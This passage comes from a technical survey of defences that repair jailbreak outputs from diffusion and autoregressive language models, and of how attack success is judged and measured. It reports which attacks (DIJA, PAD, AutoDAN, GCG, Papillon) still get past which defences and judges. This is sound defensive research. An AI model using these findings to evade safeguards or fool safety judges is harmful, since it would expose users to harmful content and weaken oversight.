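DiffuGuard did worse in the tests by Lee and colleagues, where DIJA succeeded on 76.5% of requests against LLaDA, compared with 51.92% in the other tests. Shorter blocks may be one reason, but the requests and judges also differed.

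### Blanking part of the prompt

DiffuGuard leaves the user's prompt unchanged, so the model refills the block with the jailbreak that produced the first draft still in place. In Lee and colleagues' defence, when a classifier flags the first block, the software blanks all 32 tokens in it and 80% of the tokens in the prompt. The model then refills both, so it answers a prompt that it has mostly written itself. A separate mechanism steers it towards a refusal during the refill.

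The defence depended heavily on blanking the prompt. On LLaDA, DIJA succeeded 85.5% of the time with no defence, 63.4% when the defence blanked the prompt, and 82.0% when it left the prompt intact. Blanking the entire first block and steering the refill therefore lowered the success rate by only 3.5 percentage points on their own. In DIJA the prompt presumably includes the planted fragments, which would explain why clearing only the model's own words did so little.

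Lee and colleagues also varied the share of the prompt that the software blanks, testing Dream against the DIJA attack. Attack success fell from 77.9% with 60% of the prompt blanked to 26.5% with all of it blanked. The same judge, Llama Guard 4, marked 64.3% of undefended Dream's answers as harmful, so blanking 60% was apparently worse than using no defence. Blanking only part of the request may have removed the words that would have made the model refuse.

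Blanking the whole prompt hides the request from the model, so most of the remaining 26.5% probably comes from drafts that the classifier never flagged, or from errors by the judge. Missed detections therefore limit how much any improvement to the repair could help here.

Blanking a prompt seems likely to ruin the answer to a harmless question that the classifier flags by mistake, and a refusal rate can't detect this damage. Lee and colleagues argue that the damage is small because refusals on XSTest rose only from 13.2% to 17.0% as the blanked share went from 60% to 100%. But their judge's instructions count any direct attempt at an answer as full compliance, however inaccurate or irrelevant. If a customer asked the bakery how to kill the yeast in a dough and got a paragraph about birthday cakes, the judge could record a success. A better test would check whether the answer still fits the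 original question.

### Broken text and stray refusals

A repair can also fail by producing unusable text. Yusuf and colleagues printed two answers from models running DiffuGuard, each with a different fault.

In the first example, PAD was used to try to get LLaDA to encourage violence. The repaired answer opens with a refusal and then introduces step-by-step instructions, but gives a warning that encouraging violence is illegal and unethical instead. It then says the instructions are over and offers help with another topic. The content is harmless, but the answer still follows the outline that the attack imposed, with refusals where the harmful content would have gone.

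In the second example, the DIJA prompt to Dream was for a campaign against hiring disabled people. The answer is a short string of fragments that ends "candidates StepStep I'm sorry, but I can with". Llama Guard 3 labelled both answers safe.

Refilling the blanks so quickly probably contributes to faults like "StepStep". In Li and colleagues' settings, the original draft has 64 steps for 128 tokens, or two tokens per step. The repair has eight steps for about 115 blanks, or 14 per step. Within a step, the model predicts each blank independently, so two neighbouring positions can receive the same word. The ban also removes the model's first choice in most positions, which makes the refill harder still. Spreading the refill over more steps would probably help, but it would take more computation.

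Lee and colleagues measured how common such text is. They called an answer broken if it was empty, repeated a token more than three times, or contained tokens that were neither English nor numbers. Across three sets of harmful requests and three attacks, the results were:

| Model | No defence | With DiffuGuard |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 0% to 0.8% broken | 1.1% to 8.7% broken |
| Dream | 0% to 7.0% broken | 67.6% to 96.7% broken |

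The figures for Dream are so high that something besides an occasional bad repair must have gone wrong. The randomness that DiffuGuard adds during drafting, which is stronger on Dream than on LLaDA, is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues found that it lowered Dream's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems only from 77.48% to 76.35%. The accuracy was the same with the audit and repair on or off, which suggests that the repair never ran on those problems. The more likely cause is the repair itself, or some mismatch between DiffuGuard and the way Lee and colleagues ran Dream.

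Their own repair left at most 1.3% of LLaDA's answers broken. It bans no tokens and refills the blanks with the model's ordinary drafting procedure, and either choice may explain the difference. But their definition of broken text doesn't cover a fluent answer to the wrong question, which is the more likely fault after blanking the prompt.

Li and colleagues instructed their judge to count filler and irrelevant text as safe. This is reasonable for measuring harm, since gibberish doesn't help an attacker, but a garbled answer is worse for the user than a plain refusal. Their comparison of remasked shares reports only attack success, so part of the improvement from 75% to 95% could come from answers that stopped making sense.

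### Checking a repair before using it

DiffuGuard puts the refilled block into the answer regardless of what it contains. The standard version of the defence by Lee and colleagues also checks only once, before the repair.

A defence for image generators does include a second check. Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026), in *GuardPaint*, work with diffusion models that start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. During the last two steps, a classifier inspects the unfinished picture for nudity or violence and maps where the unsafe content is. A separate model repaints roughly the 15% of the picture that scores highest on the map. It produces five candidate repairs, and the same classifier then scores each one:

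$$u = \max(S - S_0 - 0.01,\ 0)\times Q \times F \times B.$$

Here $S$ is the candidate's safety score and $S_0$ is the score of the unrepaired picture. $Q$ is 1 if the candidate meets a minimum standard of visual quality and 0 otherwise, and $F$ is 1 if it matches the prompt well enough and 0 otherwise. $B$, between 0 and 1, is the classifier's confidence that the repair has suppressed the unsafe content. The candidate with the highest $u$ replaces the original if its $u$ is above zero.

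For example, suppose the original scores 0.30 for safety. A candidate that scores 0.90 but no longer matches the prompt gets $u=0$. Another scores 0.70, passes both standards and has $B=0.8$, so it gets 0.39 × 0.8 = 0.312 and is chosen. The formula therefore rejects a repair that makes the picture safe by ruining it. A judge that scores only harm would miss the same fault in DiffuGuard's broken text.

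In Dhoot and colleagues' main results, attack success fell for every combination of attack and image model, but by very different amounts. On the older model Stable Diffusion 1.5, the success rate of an attack that rewrites requests in innocent-sounding words fell from 8.25% to 1.94%. On the newer FLUX.1-dev, the success rate of an attack that searches for prompts that get past safety filters fell only from 8.25% to 6.99%. The researchers took the success rates without the defence from a published benchmark instead of rerunning the models, so small differences may not mean much. On models like FLUX.1-dev, the generator's remaining steps sometimes partly overwrote the repair and left a blurred region.

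GuardPaint's second check has two weaknesses that a version for text should avoid. First, the same classifier does both checks, so anything it can't recognise will pass twice. In a test on new images, it correctly identified only 78% of those showing nudity. Second, if all five candidates fail, the system keeps the original picture, even though the classifier has flagged it as unsafe. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that this gives no safety benefit. An operator who cares more about safety than about always returning a picture could block the original instead.

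Rerunning DiffuGuard's audit can't check the repair, because the safety divergence depends only on the prompt and would be the same as before. A second check has to examine the new text. Lee and colleagues' classifier might do this with little compute, since it needs only the hidden states of the refilled block, but they trained it for first drafts and it could be less accurate on repaired ones. A separate guard model could check the text itself.

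On LLaDA under PAD, failed repairs of flagged drafts probably account for about 29 of the roughly 60 percentage points of attack success that remain. A second check that caught and withheld nine in ten of these failed repairs would lower attack success from about 60% to about 34%. The remaining successes would include attacks that the audit missed, since a check on repairs alone would never examine them.

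Refusing after a failed repair would also rarely affect harmless users, because the second check would run only on drafts the audit had already flagged. The software could instead try another repair with a different random set of blanks, but the jailbreak would still be in the prompt, so several attempts might fail in the same way. If the check also scored the original draft, as GuardPaint's does, the software could keep a refusal that the audit had flagged by mistake instead of replacing it with something worse.

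## Rewriting answers in models that write from left to right

An autoregressive model can't refill blanks in the middle of an answer as a diffusion model does, because it chooses each token using only the text before it. To repair an answer, the software must have a model rewrite it from the beginning or from a later point.

### Critique and rewrite

The simplest procedure needs nothing but prompts. Gallego (2024), in *Merging Improves Self-Critique Against Jailbreak Attacks*, describes three steps:

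1. The model drafts an answer to the user's message.
2. The software asks the model to identify ways in which the draft is harmful, unethical or illegal.
3. The software asks the model to rewrite the draft in the light of that critique, leaving out the harmful content.

The procedure has no separate audit. The critique prompt takes it for granted that something is wrong, so harmless drafts get rewritten too.

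If $x'$ is the jailbreak prompt and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the model samples a draft $y_o$, a critique $y_c$ and a revision $y_r$ in turn:

$$y_o \sim p(y \mid x', \theta), \qquad y_c \sim p(y \mid x', y_o, \theta), \qquad y_r \sim p(y \mid x', y_o, y_c, \theta).$$

The jailbreak prompt stays in the model's context while it drafts, criticises and rewrites its answer. If a customer has drawn the bakery's chatbot into a role-play, the role-play is still there when the chatbot criticises and rewrites the recipe. But the rewriter has an advantage over the drafter because it gets a new safety instruction and can see the harmful text itself, not just a disguised request for it.

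Gallego tested the procedure on harmful requests combined with jailbreak prompts from internet forums, using the classifier Llama Guard 2 as the judge. The table gives attack success rates.

| Defence | Mistral-7B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 70% |
| The model criticises and rewrites its own draft | 79% | 10% |
| A separate critic writes the critique | 54% | 4% |
| Merged model, no rewriting | 88% | 79% |
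| Merged model criticises and rewrites its own draft | 21% | 0% |

The smaller model was poor at correcting itself. Giving it a separate critic helped. The critic was Prometheus, a model fine-tuned to judge answers against stated criteria. Because running two models takes more time and memory, Gallego also merged them by averaging their weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_{\text{critic}}.$$

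This is possible because the Prometheus models are themselves fine-tuned versions of Mistral and Mixtral, so their weights correspond one to one.

Without rewriting, merging made Mistral more robust by only three points and made Mixtral less robust, although Gallego concludes that it makes the models more robust. The benefit appears when the merged model rewrites. The drop from 54% to 21% on Mistral is more likely to come from the merged model being better at acting on critiques than from it writing better ones, because a model that is half critic should criticise no better than the full critic did. The merged model was also more capable in general, scoring 35% on a set of school mathematics problems on which the original scored 14%.

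Three rounds of writing are slow, so Gallego also fine-tuned Mistral on 468 training prompts to prefer its revised answers to its original drafts. The fine-tuned model answered without critique or revision, and attack success fell to 2%, or 6% for jailbreak templates it hadn't been trained on. These figures don't measure over-refusal, so a model that refused everything would have scored even better. The fine-tuned model also has no repair step, so nothing corrects an answer when the training fails.

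### A separate correction model

*Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains a small model solely to correct other models' answers. This model reads the user's question and the draft, then writes the answer the user sees. Because it needs only text, an operator can attach it to a model rented over the internet.

Ji and colleagues collected answers from open-weight models such as Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2 for the training data. GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and human annotators revised the answers to make them more helpful, harmless and honest, but left those that were already good enough unchanged. The corrector first learned to copy answers and then to correct them. This warm-up improved the final results.

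The 7-billion-parameter version raised harmlessness scores by an average of 23.8% across eleven models on two sets of safety questions, and raised the helpfulness of the answers by 21.9%. Models with strong safety training gained less. For Llama 2 70B's chat version, harmlessness rose by only 2.4% on one set and 4.1% on the other.

Ji and colleagues also compared Aligner with self-critique, in which the model criticises and revises its own answers. Aligner raised GPT-4's harmlessness by 26.9%, compared with 15.3% for self-critique. On Beaver-7B, a model already fine-tuned for safety, self-critique lowered harmlessness by 11.6%, while Aligner raised it by 9.0%. On Llama 2 13B, however, revision prompts from an earlier method called Constitutional AI raised harmlessness by 27.4%, more than Aligner's 19.5%. The test questions were not jailbreaks, so these results don't show how well Aligner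 defends against them.

### How a corrector can make a safe answer unsafe

Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, tested Aligner on newer models, as one of sixteen defences. Their results for Llama 3.1 8B point in opposite directions:

| Llama 3.1 8B | No defence | With Aligner |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to plain harmful requests | 2.51% | 23.81% |
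| Attack success, average of nine jailbreaks | 34.00% | 4.22% |
| Harmless requests refused | 8.00% | 16.40% |
| Utility of answers to harmless requests | 76.00% | 44.84% |

The alarming result in the first row comes from the 200 harmful prompts in XSTest, which ask for harmful things openly, so it doesn't measure jailbreaks. The second row uses 50 requests from another collection, AdvBench, each put through nine attacks. Aligner did well there, cutting the success rate of the strongest attack, AutoDAN, from 76% to 2%. With Aligner, no attack succeeded more than 8% of the time.

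The rise in the first row is too large to be chance. Mia and colleagues' published accuracy figures imply that 45 of the 189 scored answers were unsafe with Aligner, and 5 of 199 without it. Even if all 11 unscored answers were safe, the unsafe rate with Aligner would be 22.5%. So about 40 requests that Llama handled safely alone got an unsafe answer after correction.

Most of those safe drafts were presumably refusals, and Aligner's training could lead it to expand them. Ji and colleagues describe some of GPT-4's refusals as overcorrected answers, neither helpful nor harmless, which Aligner improved by adding information. Adding information helps when the question is harmless, but when it is harmful, the missing information is what the refusal withheld. The corrector reads the harmful question alongside the refusal and writes the final answer, so that answer's safety depends on the corrector's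 judgement. A small corrector built on a 2023 or 2024 model may well have worse judgement than the model it corrects.

Aligner doesn't make every refusal unsafe, though. Under GCG, one of the nine attacks, Llama answered all 50 prompts safely both with and without Aligner. AdvBench's requests ask bluntly for harmful material, whereas XSTest's harmful prompts are short questions written to resemble its harmless ones, so a corrector may more easily mistake them for ordinary questions that need a fuller answer. A language model judged both tests, but people checked its verdicts only for the jailbreaks, so some of the 45 unsafe answers may be judge errors. When Qwen3.5 4B drafted the answers, the share of unsafe answers to the plain requests rose only slightly, from 3.67% to 4.08%.

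Aligner makes Llama safer overall only if jailbreaks make up more than about 42% of harmful requests, because it raises the rate of unsafe answers by 21.3 percentage points on plain harmful requests and lowers it by 29.8 points on jailbreaks. The actual share may be lower, since most people who want something harmful probably ask for it plainly before trying a jailbreak.

Users who ask harmless questions also get worse answers and wait longer. The utility score, which averages the relevance, quality and helpfulness of answers to XSTest's 250 harmless questions, fell by two fifths. The average response time rose from 14 seconds to 93.

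Much of this damage seems avoidable. If an audit examined each draft first and sent only the unsafe ones to the corrector, refusals and good answers would reach the user unchanged.

### Rewriting only uncertain drafts

SafeBehavior, the system of prompts by Zhao and colleagues, has such an audit and rewrites only the drafts that it scores as borderline.

The rewriter gets the user's message, the draft, a content policy and a list of the risks the audit found. The user's message still contains the jailbreak, so the rewriter is exposed to it, as in Gallego's procedure. Its instructions put safety ahead of both the original answer and the user's intent. It may keep useful information only if that information is clearly safe, and it may drop anything doubtful. Aligner, by contrast, was trained to make answers both more helpful and more harmless.

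With no defence, five attacks on Qwen2.5 7B succeeded 34% to 84% of the time. With SafeBehavior, four of them never succeeded, and the fifth, Papillon, which generates and varies its prompts automatically, succeeded 5% of the time. The pattern was the same on Mistral 7B, where Papillon succeeded 8% of the time. Zhao and colleagues also tested an attack that builds up over several turns of conversation. It succeeded 14% of the time against SafeBehavior and 72% to 96% of the time against four other defences.

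The revision stage did not appear to make the system safer. When the system checked only the request and the draft, without rewriting, Papillon succeeded 1% of the time and the other four attacks never did. This was slightly better than the full system, probably because a system with no rewriter has to refuse uncertain drafts, and a refusal can't leak anything. The difference was only a handful of prompts, though, so it may be chance.

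With the revision stage alone, attacks succeeded 10% of the time on average, compared with about half the time against either model undefended. They succeeded most often when the harmful request was nested inside fiction (20%) or disguised as a set of rules for the model (18%).

The case for the revision stage therefore has to rest on what it saves for harmless users, which the false-alarm test didn't measure.

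### Backing up in mid-answer

Rewriting a whole answer wastes the good parts. An alternative is to stop when the answer goes wrong, back up, and continue differently.

*RAIN* (2023) lets a model revise its answer while writing it, without changing the model's weights. It treats the possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a short run of tokens. The model extends a branch, evaluates what it has written, and rewinds to try another branch if the result is poor, which takes more computation each time.

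Later methods train the model to signal that it needs to back up. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) added a reset token to the model's vocabulary. When the model produces this token, the software removes everything before it from the final answer, and the model starts again. The rejected text stays in the model's context, where it may help the model recognise what to avoid. On openly harmful prompts, the method reduced the share of unsafe answers from 5.3% to 1.5% for Llama 3 8B and from 10.6% to 6.1% for Gemma 2 2B.

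After training on examples of resetting, Llama reset on only 0.2% of the harmful prompts. This rose to 49.9% after a further stage of training, in which it learned to prefer answers that open unsafely and then reset over answers that are unsafe throughout. Since Llama would have answered only about 5% of these prompts unsafely without resetting, most of the resets must have been unnecessary. They did little harm, because the model almost never reset on ordinary tasks.

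A reset late in a long answer throws away a lot of acceptable text. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) instead have the model write a token naming the type of violation, then one meaning "backtrack by $X$ tokens". If the bakery's chatbot had written 40 tokens of shop history and six of the recipe, it would backtrack by six, and the software would delete only those six from the user's copy. The deleted tokens remain in the model's context, so they can still make it more likely to return to the recipe.

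To create training examples, Sel and colleagues took good answers and inserted a harmful passage at a random point where it fitted the context. The original answer then showed the model exactly how far to back up and how to continue. After this fine-tuning they used reinforcement learning, with another model as the critic:

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe answer without backtracking | +1.0 |
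| Backtracked from harmful text and continued well | +1.0 |
| Backtracked from harmful text, but continued unsafely or badly | −0.2 |
| Backtracked from harmless text | −0.5 |
| Wrote harmful text without backtracking | −1.0 |

Under these rewards, a model that backtracks and then writes harmful text anyway loses only 0.2. It loses 1.0 for writing the same text without backtracking, even though the user sees a harmful answer in both cases.

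Sel and colleagues tested five models with an attack that plants harmful text in the middle of an answer. Against Llama 3 8B, it succeeded 81% of the time before any of the training, 5% after the fine-tuning, and 3% after both the fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning. Across the five models, adding the reinforcement learning made almost no difference to this attack. The test favours the defence because the fine-tuning examples closely resemble the attack, with both putting a harmful passage inside an otherwise normal answer.

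FMM, the token-by-token defence by Dong and colleagues, backs up by only one token and shifts the model's hidden states towards refusal for the second try:

$$\mathbf{H}' = \mathbf{H} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{refusal}}, \qquad \mathbf{v}_{\text{refusal}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{H}^{\,i}_{\text{refusal}} - \mathbf{H}^{\,i}_{\text{reply}}\right).$$

The vector $\mathbf{v}_{\text{refusal}}$ is the average difference between the model's hidden states on requests it refuses and on requests it answers, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the vector is applied. Dong and colleagues applied the vector at layers 12 to 15 in their tests.

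With FMM, the share of unsafe responses from Qwen 2 fell from 74% to 18% under an attack that gives the model harmful text to continue, from 36% to 2% under AutoDAN, and from 21% to 6% under PAIR, which refines its prompts over repeated attempts. Llama 2 already gave few unsafe responses to AutoDAN and PAIR, and its rates were two percentage points higher with FMM, a difference that could easily be noise.

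FMM repairs an answer by leaving the earlier tokens in place and steering the rest towards a refusal, so the user may get a harmful opening followed by an apology. If the answer was legitimate, the user loses the rest of it.

### Rewriting marked passages

A rewriter might do better if the problem words were marked in its input. *AEGIS* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to hate speech in English, Chinese and Korean. A detector marks the offensive passages in a text, labels each as mild or strong, and identifies the group under attack. A general-purpose language model then rewrites the text with these notes in its prompt. The detector checks the result for toxicity and change of meaning, and sends it back for up to three rounds of revision.

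Park and colleagues compared the system with and without the marks. Toxicity and similarity of meaning range from 0 to 1, and the last two columns show another language model's ratings out of 5.

| Method | Similarity of meaning | Toxicity | Meaning kept (rated) | Toxicity removed (rated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 0.82 | 0.84 | 1.87 | 4.37 |
| Marks | 0.90 | 0.35 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Marks and repeated revision | 0.88 | 0.25 | 3.19 | 4.66 |

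The marks helped the rewriter preserve meaning. Their effect on toxicity is less clear, because the automatic score improved greatly but the rating got slightly worse. The automatic score partly depends on the detector that placed the marks, so it may favour text rewritten to satisfy that detector. Park and colleagues conclude only that marks can be useful, depending on the rewriting model and the language.

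AEGIS wasn't built for jailbreaks, and it's unclear whether its approach would work on them. A rewriter can often soften an insult and keep the point. In the bakery's recipe, the quantities and baking times are the harmful part, so a rewrite that preserved their meaning would preserve the recipe. A jailbreak repair would need to use the marks to decide what to delete, then test whether the deleted information was really gone. It would also need a detector good enough not to miss a whole paragraph of the recipe, though one missed ingredient may not matter. On English text, the F1 score for marking offensive words, which penalises both missed words and false alarms, was about 78%.

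### Refusing or rewriting

Rewriting is worth the risk only if it gives the user something legitimate, such as the bakery's history without the recipe. A poor rewrite might remove the list of ingredients but leave the method, while a refusal would withhold both. Many jailbreaks contain no legitimate request, so refusing them deprives the user of nothing legitimate.

Usually the software doesn't know which kind of request it has. Suppose the audit gives a probability $p$ that a draft is harmful. Let $H$ be the cost of showing a harmful answer, $L$ the cost of refusing a harmless request, $d$ the cost of needlessly rewriting a harmless answer, and $r$ the chance that a harmful draft is still harmful after rewriting. The expected costs are then:

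- release the draft: $pH$
- rewrite it: $prH + (1-p)d$
- refuse: $(1-p)L$

In an invented example, a needless refusal counts as a loss of 1, a needless rewrite as 0.2, and a harmful answer as 50. If the rewriter fails on one harmful draft in ten, rewriting has the lowest expected loss when $p$ is between about 0.4% and 14%. The software should release the draft below that range and refuse above it.

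When Mistral-7B criticised and rewrote its own drafts, attack success fell only from 91% to 79%, so $r$ was roughly 0.87. With a rewriter this weak and the same costs, rewriting is never the best choice, whatever the value of $p$. The software should release drafts with $p$ below about 2% and refuse the rest.

This supports SafeBehavior's plan to rewrite only drafts with middle scores, but its middle score of 0.5 looks too high, because rewriting suits drafts that are probably fine. The score isn't a calibrated probability, but if half of such drafts were harmful, refusing would have a much lower expected loss than rewriting under the losses assumed here.

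### Holding back the answer

Chatbots usually stream their answers, showing each word as the model produces it. A defence can't repair text that the user has already read, so it has to hold back any text it might still change.

Critique and rewrite makes the user wait the longest. At 50 tokens per second, a 300-token draft and a critique of the same length take six seconds each, so the user waits 12 seconds for the first word of the revision. A separate corrector has to wait for the complete draft but can then stream its own version.

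*Stream Aligner* (2025) shortens the wait by correcting one sentence at a time. It copies a good sentence or rewrites a bad one, and the model continues from the corrected text. The user could see each sentence as soon as it is ready. However, the corrector may miss harm that emerges only when several innocent-looking sentences are read together, and the user would already have seen the earlier ones by the time it emerges.

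Sel and colleagues propose combining backtracking by a set number of tokens with a small buffer, which would allow correction in nearly real time. A buffer of 50 tokens would delay the text by one second at the speed above. But the buffer has to be longer than the harmful passage, because the model backtracks only after writing the passage. If the model wrote 80 harmful tokens before backtracking, the user would already have seen the first 30.

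The reset token creates a worse problem because the model can reset at any time, so an operator would have to hold back the whole answer to guarantee that the user never sees text the model later rejects. Zhang, Chi and colleagues measured an average delay of one second before the first useful token on harmful prompts, along with a 12% drop in useful output per second.

Holding back or rewriting an agent's final answer doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Mia and colleagues tested agents, which plan, use tools and store memories as well as write answers. Under an attack aimed at planning, 91% of the agent's plans were unsafe but only 12% of its final answers were. Having the model evaluate itself reduced the unsafe answers to zero, but 94% of the plans were still unsafe. To prevent harmful actions, an operator would have to audit each action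 before the agent carries it out.

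## Measuring what still gets through, and what the defence costs

An attack success rate depends on the judge as well as the defence. Yusuf and colleagues ran DIJA against Dream on AdvBench requests, with DiffuGuard switched on, and scored the answers with two classifiers. Attack success was 6.0% using the classifier from HarmBench, another public benchmark of harmful requests, and 56.0% using Llama Guard 3.

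### Choosing a judge

With no defence running, the two classifiers flagged almost the same share of answers, 84.6% and 84.0%. With DiffuGuard on, the lowest rate Yusuf and colleagues report across the settings they tried was 56.0% for Llama Guard and 6.0% for HarmBench's classifier. These two figures may come from different settings. That can't explain the gap if both classifiers scored every setting, because Llama Guard would then have flagged at least 56.0% of answers in the setting where HarmBench's classifier flagged 6.0%.

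A more likely cause is that DiffuGuard changed the kind of text the judges had to read. Suppose a judge flags a share $s$ of harmful answers and a share $f$ of harmless ones. If the true share of harmful answers is $p$, the judge reports

$$\hat{p} = sp + f(1-p).$$

As long as $s$ and $f$ stay fixed, a defence changes the reported rate by $(s-f)$ times the true change. With $s=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, a true fall of 50 points is reported as 40, which is not badly misleading. But broken text can change $s$ and $f$. Lee and colleagues found that at least two thirds of Dream's answers were broken when DiffuGuard was on. The HarmBench classifier checks whether an answer completes a harmful task, which a string of fragments rarely does, while Llama Guard may flag the same fragments for their subject matter.

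Li and colleagues compared three judges on their own results. Each cell shows attack success without and then with the defence.

| Model and attack | Llama Guard 3 | Human reviewers | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, WildJailbreak | 7.75% → 2.45% | 22.50% → 6.00% | 23.95% → 8.50% |
| LLaDA, PAD | 86.54% → 17.12% | 91.50% → 21.50% | 93.65% → 24.42% |
| Dream, WildJailbreak | 0.40% → 0.10% | 2.00% → 0.50% | 3.30% → 1.05% |
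| Dream, PAD | 70.38% → 19.42% | 90.00% → 30.50% | 99.23% → 37.31% |

The defended GPT-4o-mini figures are identical to those Li and colleagues give elsewhere for DiffuGuard plus a self-reminder, so the table probably reports results for that combination, not DiffuGuard alone.

For PAD on LLaDA, the judges agree more closely on how much attack success fell than on its level. The fall was 80% according to Llama Guard, 77% according to the reviewers and 74% according to GPT-4o-mini. This agreement is reassuring here, but it doesn't hold in general. In Yusuf and colleagues' test on Dream, attack success fell by 93% according to one judge and 33% according to the other.

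Li and colleagues treat the human labels as the gold standard, but the reviewers read only 200 answers per dataset and marked only whether the model tried to refuse. Under that rule, an apology followed by instructions could pass as safe, and harmless gibberish could count as a successful attack. Similar overall rates also don't prove that two judges flagged the same answers, since a person and a classifier could each flag 20 answers in 100 with no overlap.

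Cohen's kappa measures agreement answer by answer:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers on which two judges agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who tested guards on encoded requests, checked GPT-5-mini against blind human labels and got 0.68 for harm and 0.79 for refusal. If the judge and the people each called half the answers harmful, a kappa of 0.68 would mean that they agreed on 84% of them.

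They had also saved every answer, so they could rescore the same text with a second judge. The second judge was more lenient throughout, but for all five guards it ranked the three set-ups in the same order as the first judge did. Rescoring saved answers takes far less work than repeating the experiment.

### Errors in both directions

A defence can score well by producing nothing usable. In one example from Yusuf and colleagues, Dream's whole answer with the perplexity filter on is the word "assistant". Llama Guard labels that answer safe, so a defence that replaced every answer with it would have an attack success rate of zero.

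Judges can also label half-repaired answers safe. Yusuf and colleagues' own defence, the Safety-Aware Denoiser, steers drafting away from known unsafe texts. When they tested it on the request for a campaign against hiring disabled people, the answer began by promising to raise awareness of stereotypes but kept the aim of getting more able-bodied candidates into work. Llama Guard labelled this answer safe too, which Yusuf and colleagues count as a mistake by the judge.

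Llama Guard may also flag harmless answers. On plain HarmBench requests to LLaDA-1.5 with DiffuGuard running, adding the denoiser lowered attack success from 4.6% to 1.8% according to HarmBench's classifier, but raised it from 7.2% to 11.0% according to Llama Guard. Yusuf and colleagues suggest that the model had started discussing the topic instead of refusing flatly, and that this change of style triggered Llama Guard. They cite earlier work in which style alone increased Llama Guard's false alarms. But they had no human labels for these answers, and they accept that some may really have become worse.

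It would help to sort answers into four groups: harmful, refused, harmless and useful, or unusable. People should then read the answers on which two judges disagree. They should also read a random sample of the rest, because both judges can make the same mistake.

### What a fall in refusals can mean

On WildJailbreak prompts, the denoiser cut LLaDA's refusal rate from 87.4% to 6.6%, while the attack success rate measured by HarmBench's classifier barely changed, from 4.6% to 4.2%. The share of answers that were neither refusals nor classified as harmful therefore rose from about 8% to about 89%. Whether this is an improvement depends on what those answers contained.

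Yusuf and colleagues think the model went from refusing outright to discussing the topic harmlessly. The bakery's chatbot, for example, would stop apologising and talk about the history of the cake. That would help a customer with an innocent interest in it.

Alternatively, the model may still have refused, but in different words. The refusal detector searches for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", so it would miss a refusal that used none of them. The denoiser may have caused such a change in wording. Its collection of unsafe texts consisted of a Llama model's answers to harmful requests, and if some of those were refusals, the denoiser would have pushed LLaDA away from the usual phrases. The detector can also make the opposite error, because it counts any answer that opens with "Hello!" or contains "I'm sorry" as a refusal, even if the model then complies.

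Some of the new answers could also be unusable. Yusuf and colleagues measured fluency only on other prompts. Harmful answers that the HarmBench classifier missed probably explain little of the 81-point fall in refusals, because the rate of harmful answers measured by Llama Guard on the same prompts rose only from 1.0% to 4.6% with DiffuGuard on. Reading 100 of the answers could probably settle most of these questions.

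A separate filter should always refuse with the same sentence, so that researchers can count its blocks exactly and separate them from the main model's own refusals. The guards in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' tests did this. In those tests, adding screening steps usually increased the number of harmless requests refused, and the guard's blocks accounted for all of the increase. The model's own refusals fell, presumably because the guard had already blocked some requests the model would have refused.

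### How many attacks and how many prompts

An average over several attacks understates the danger from someone who can try them all. Suppose the bakery has ten secrets, and each of five attacks extracts a different two. The average attack success rate is 20%, but an attacker who tries all five gets every secret. For a set of requests $B$ and a set of attacks $A$, the second figure is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\max_{a\in A} s_a(b),$$

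where $s_a(b)$ is 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on request $b$ and 0 otherwise. With the best single guard, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that at least one attack succeeded on 66% of requests for one main model and 82% for the other. The averages per attack were only 17% to 20%.

An average attack success rate also depends on how many ineffective attacks it includes. GCG, which appends a machine-generated string to the request, never succeeded against three of the four undefended models in Li and colleagues' tests. Including it lowers those models' averages both with and without DiffuGuard.

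The number of prompts limits how small an effect a test can detect. JailbreakBench has 100 requests, so a difference of three percentage points is three answers. For example, with DiffuGuard running on LLaDA-1.5, adding the denoiser lowered DIJA's success rate from 78% to 75%. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, a test of six defences that act on the input, use the Wilson interval, which remains reliable for rates near 0% or 100%:

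$$\frac{k+\tfrac{1}{2}z^2 \pm z\sqrt{k(n-k)/n+\tfrac{1}{4}z^2}}{n+z^2}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of successful attacks among $n$ prompts, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With $k=75$ and $n=100$, this becomes

$$\frac{76.9 \pm 8.7}{103.8},$$

or 65.7% to 82.5%. The interval for 78 successes runs from 68.9% to 85.0%, so the two overlap almost completely. An approximate interval for the difference itself is

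$$0.03 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.78\times 0.22}{100}+\frac{0.75\times 0.25}{100}} = 0.03 \pm 0.117.$$

Attack success fell from 78% to 75% with the denoiser, but the true effect could be anything from a 15-point fall to a 9-point rise. An evaluator would need about 1,500 prompts per condition to distinguish a fall that small from no effect. In the same test, PAD lowered attack success from 55% to 37%, and the interval for that difference, 4 to 32 points, excludes zero.

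Comparing the two conditions prompt by prompt can reduce that number, because only answers whose label changed count in the comparison. If three answers went from harmful to safe and none went the other way, a result that one-sided would happen by chance a quarter of the time. With six such changes and none the other way, the probability falls to about 3%.

### What harmless users pay

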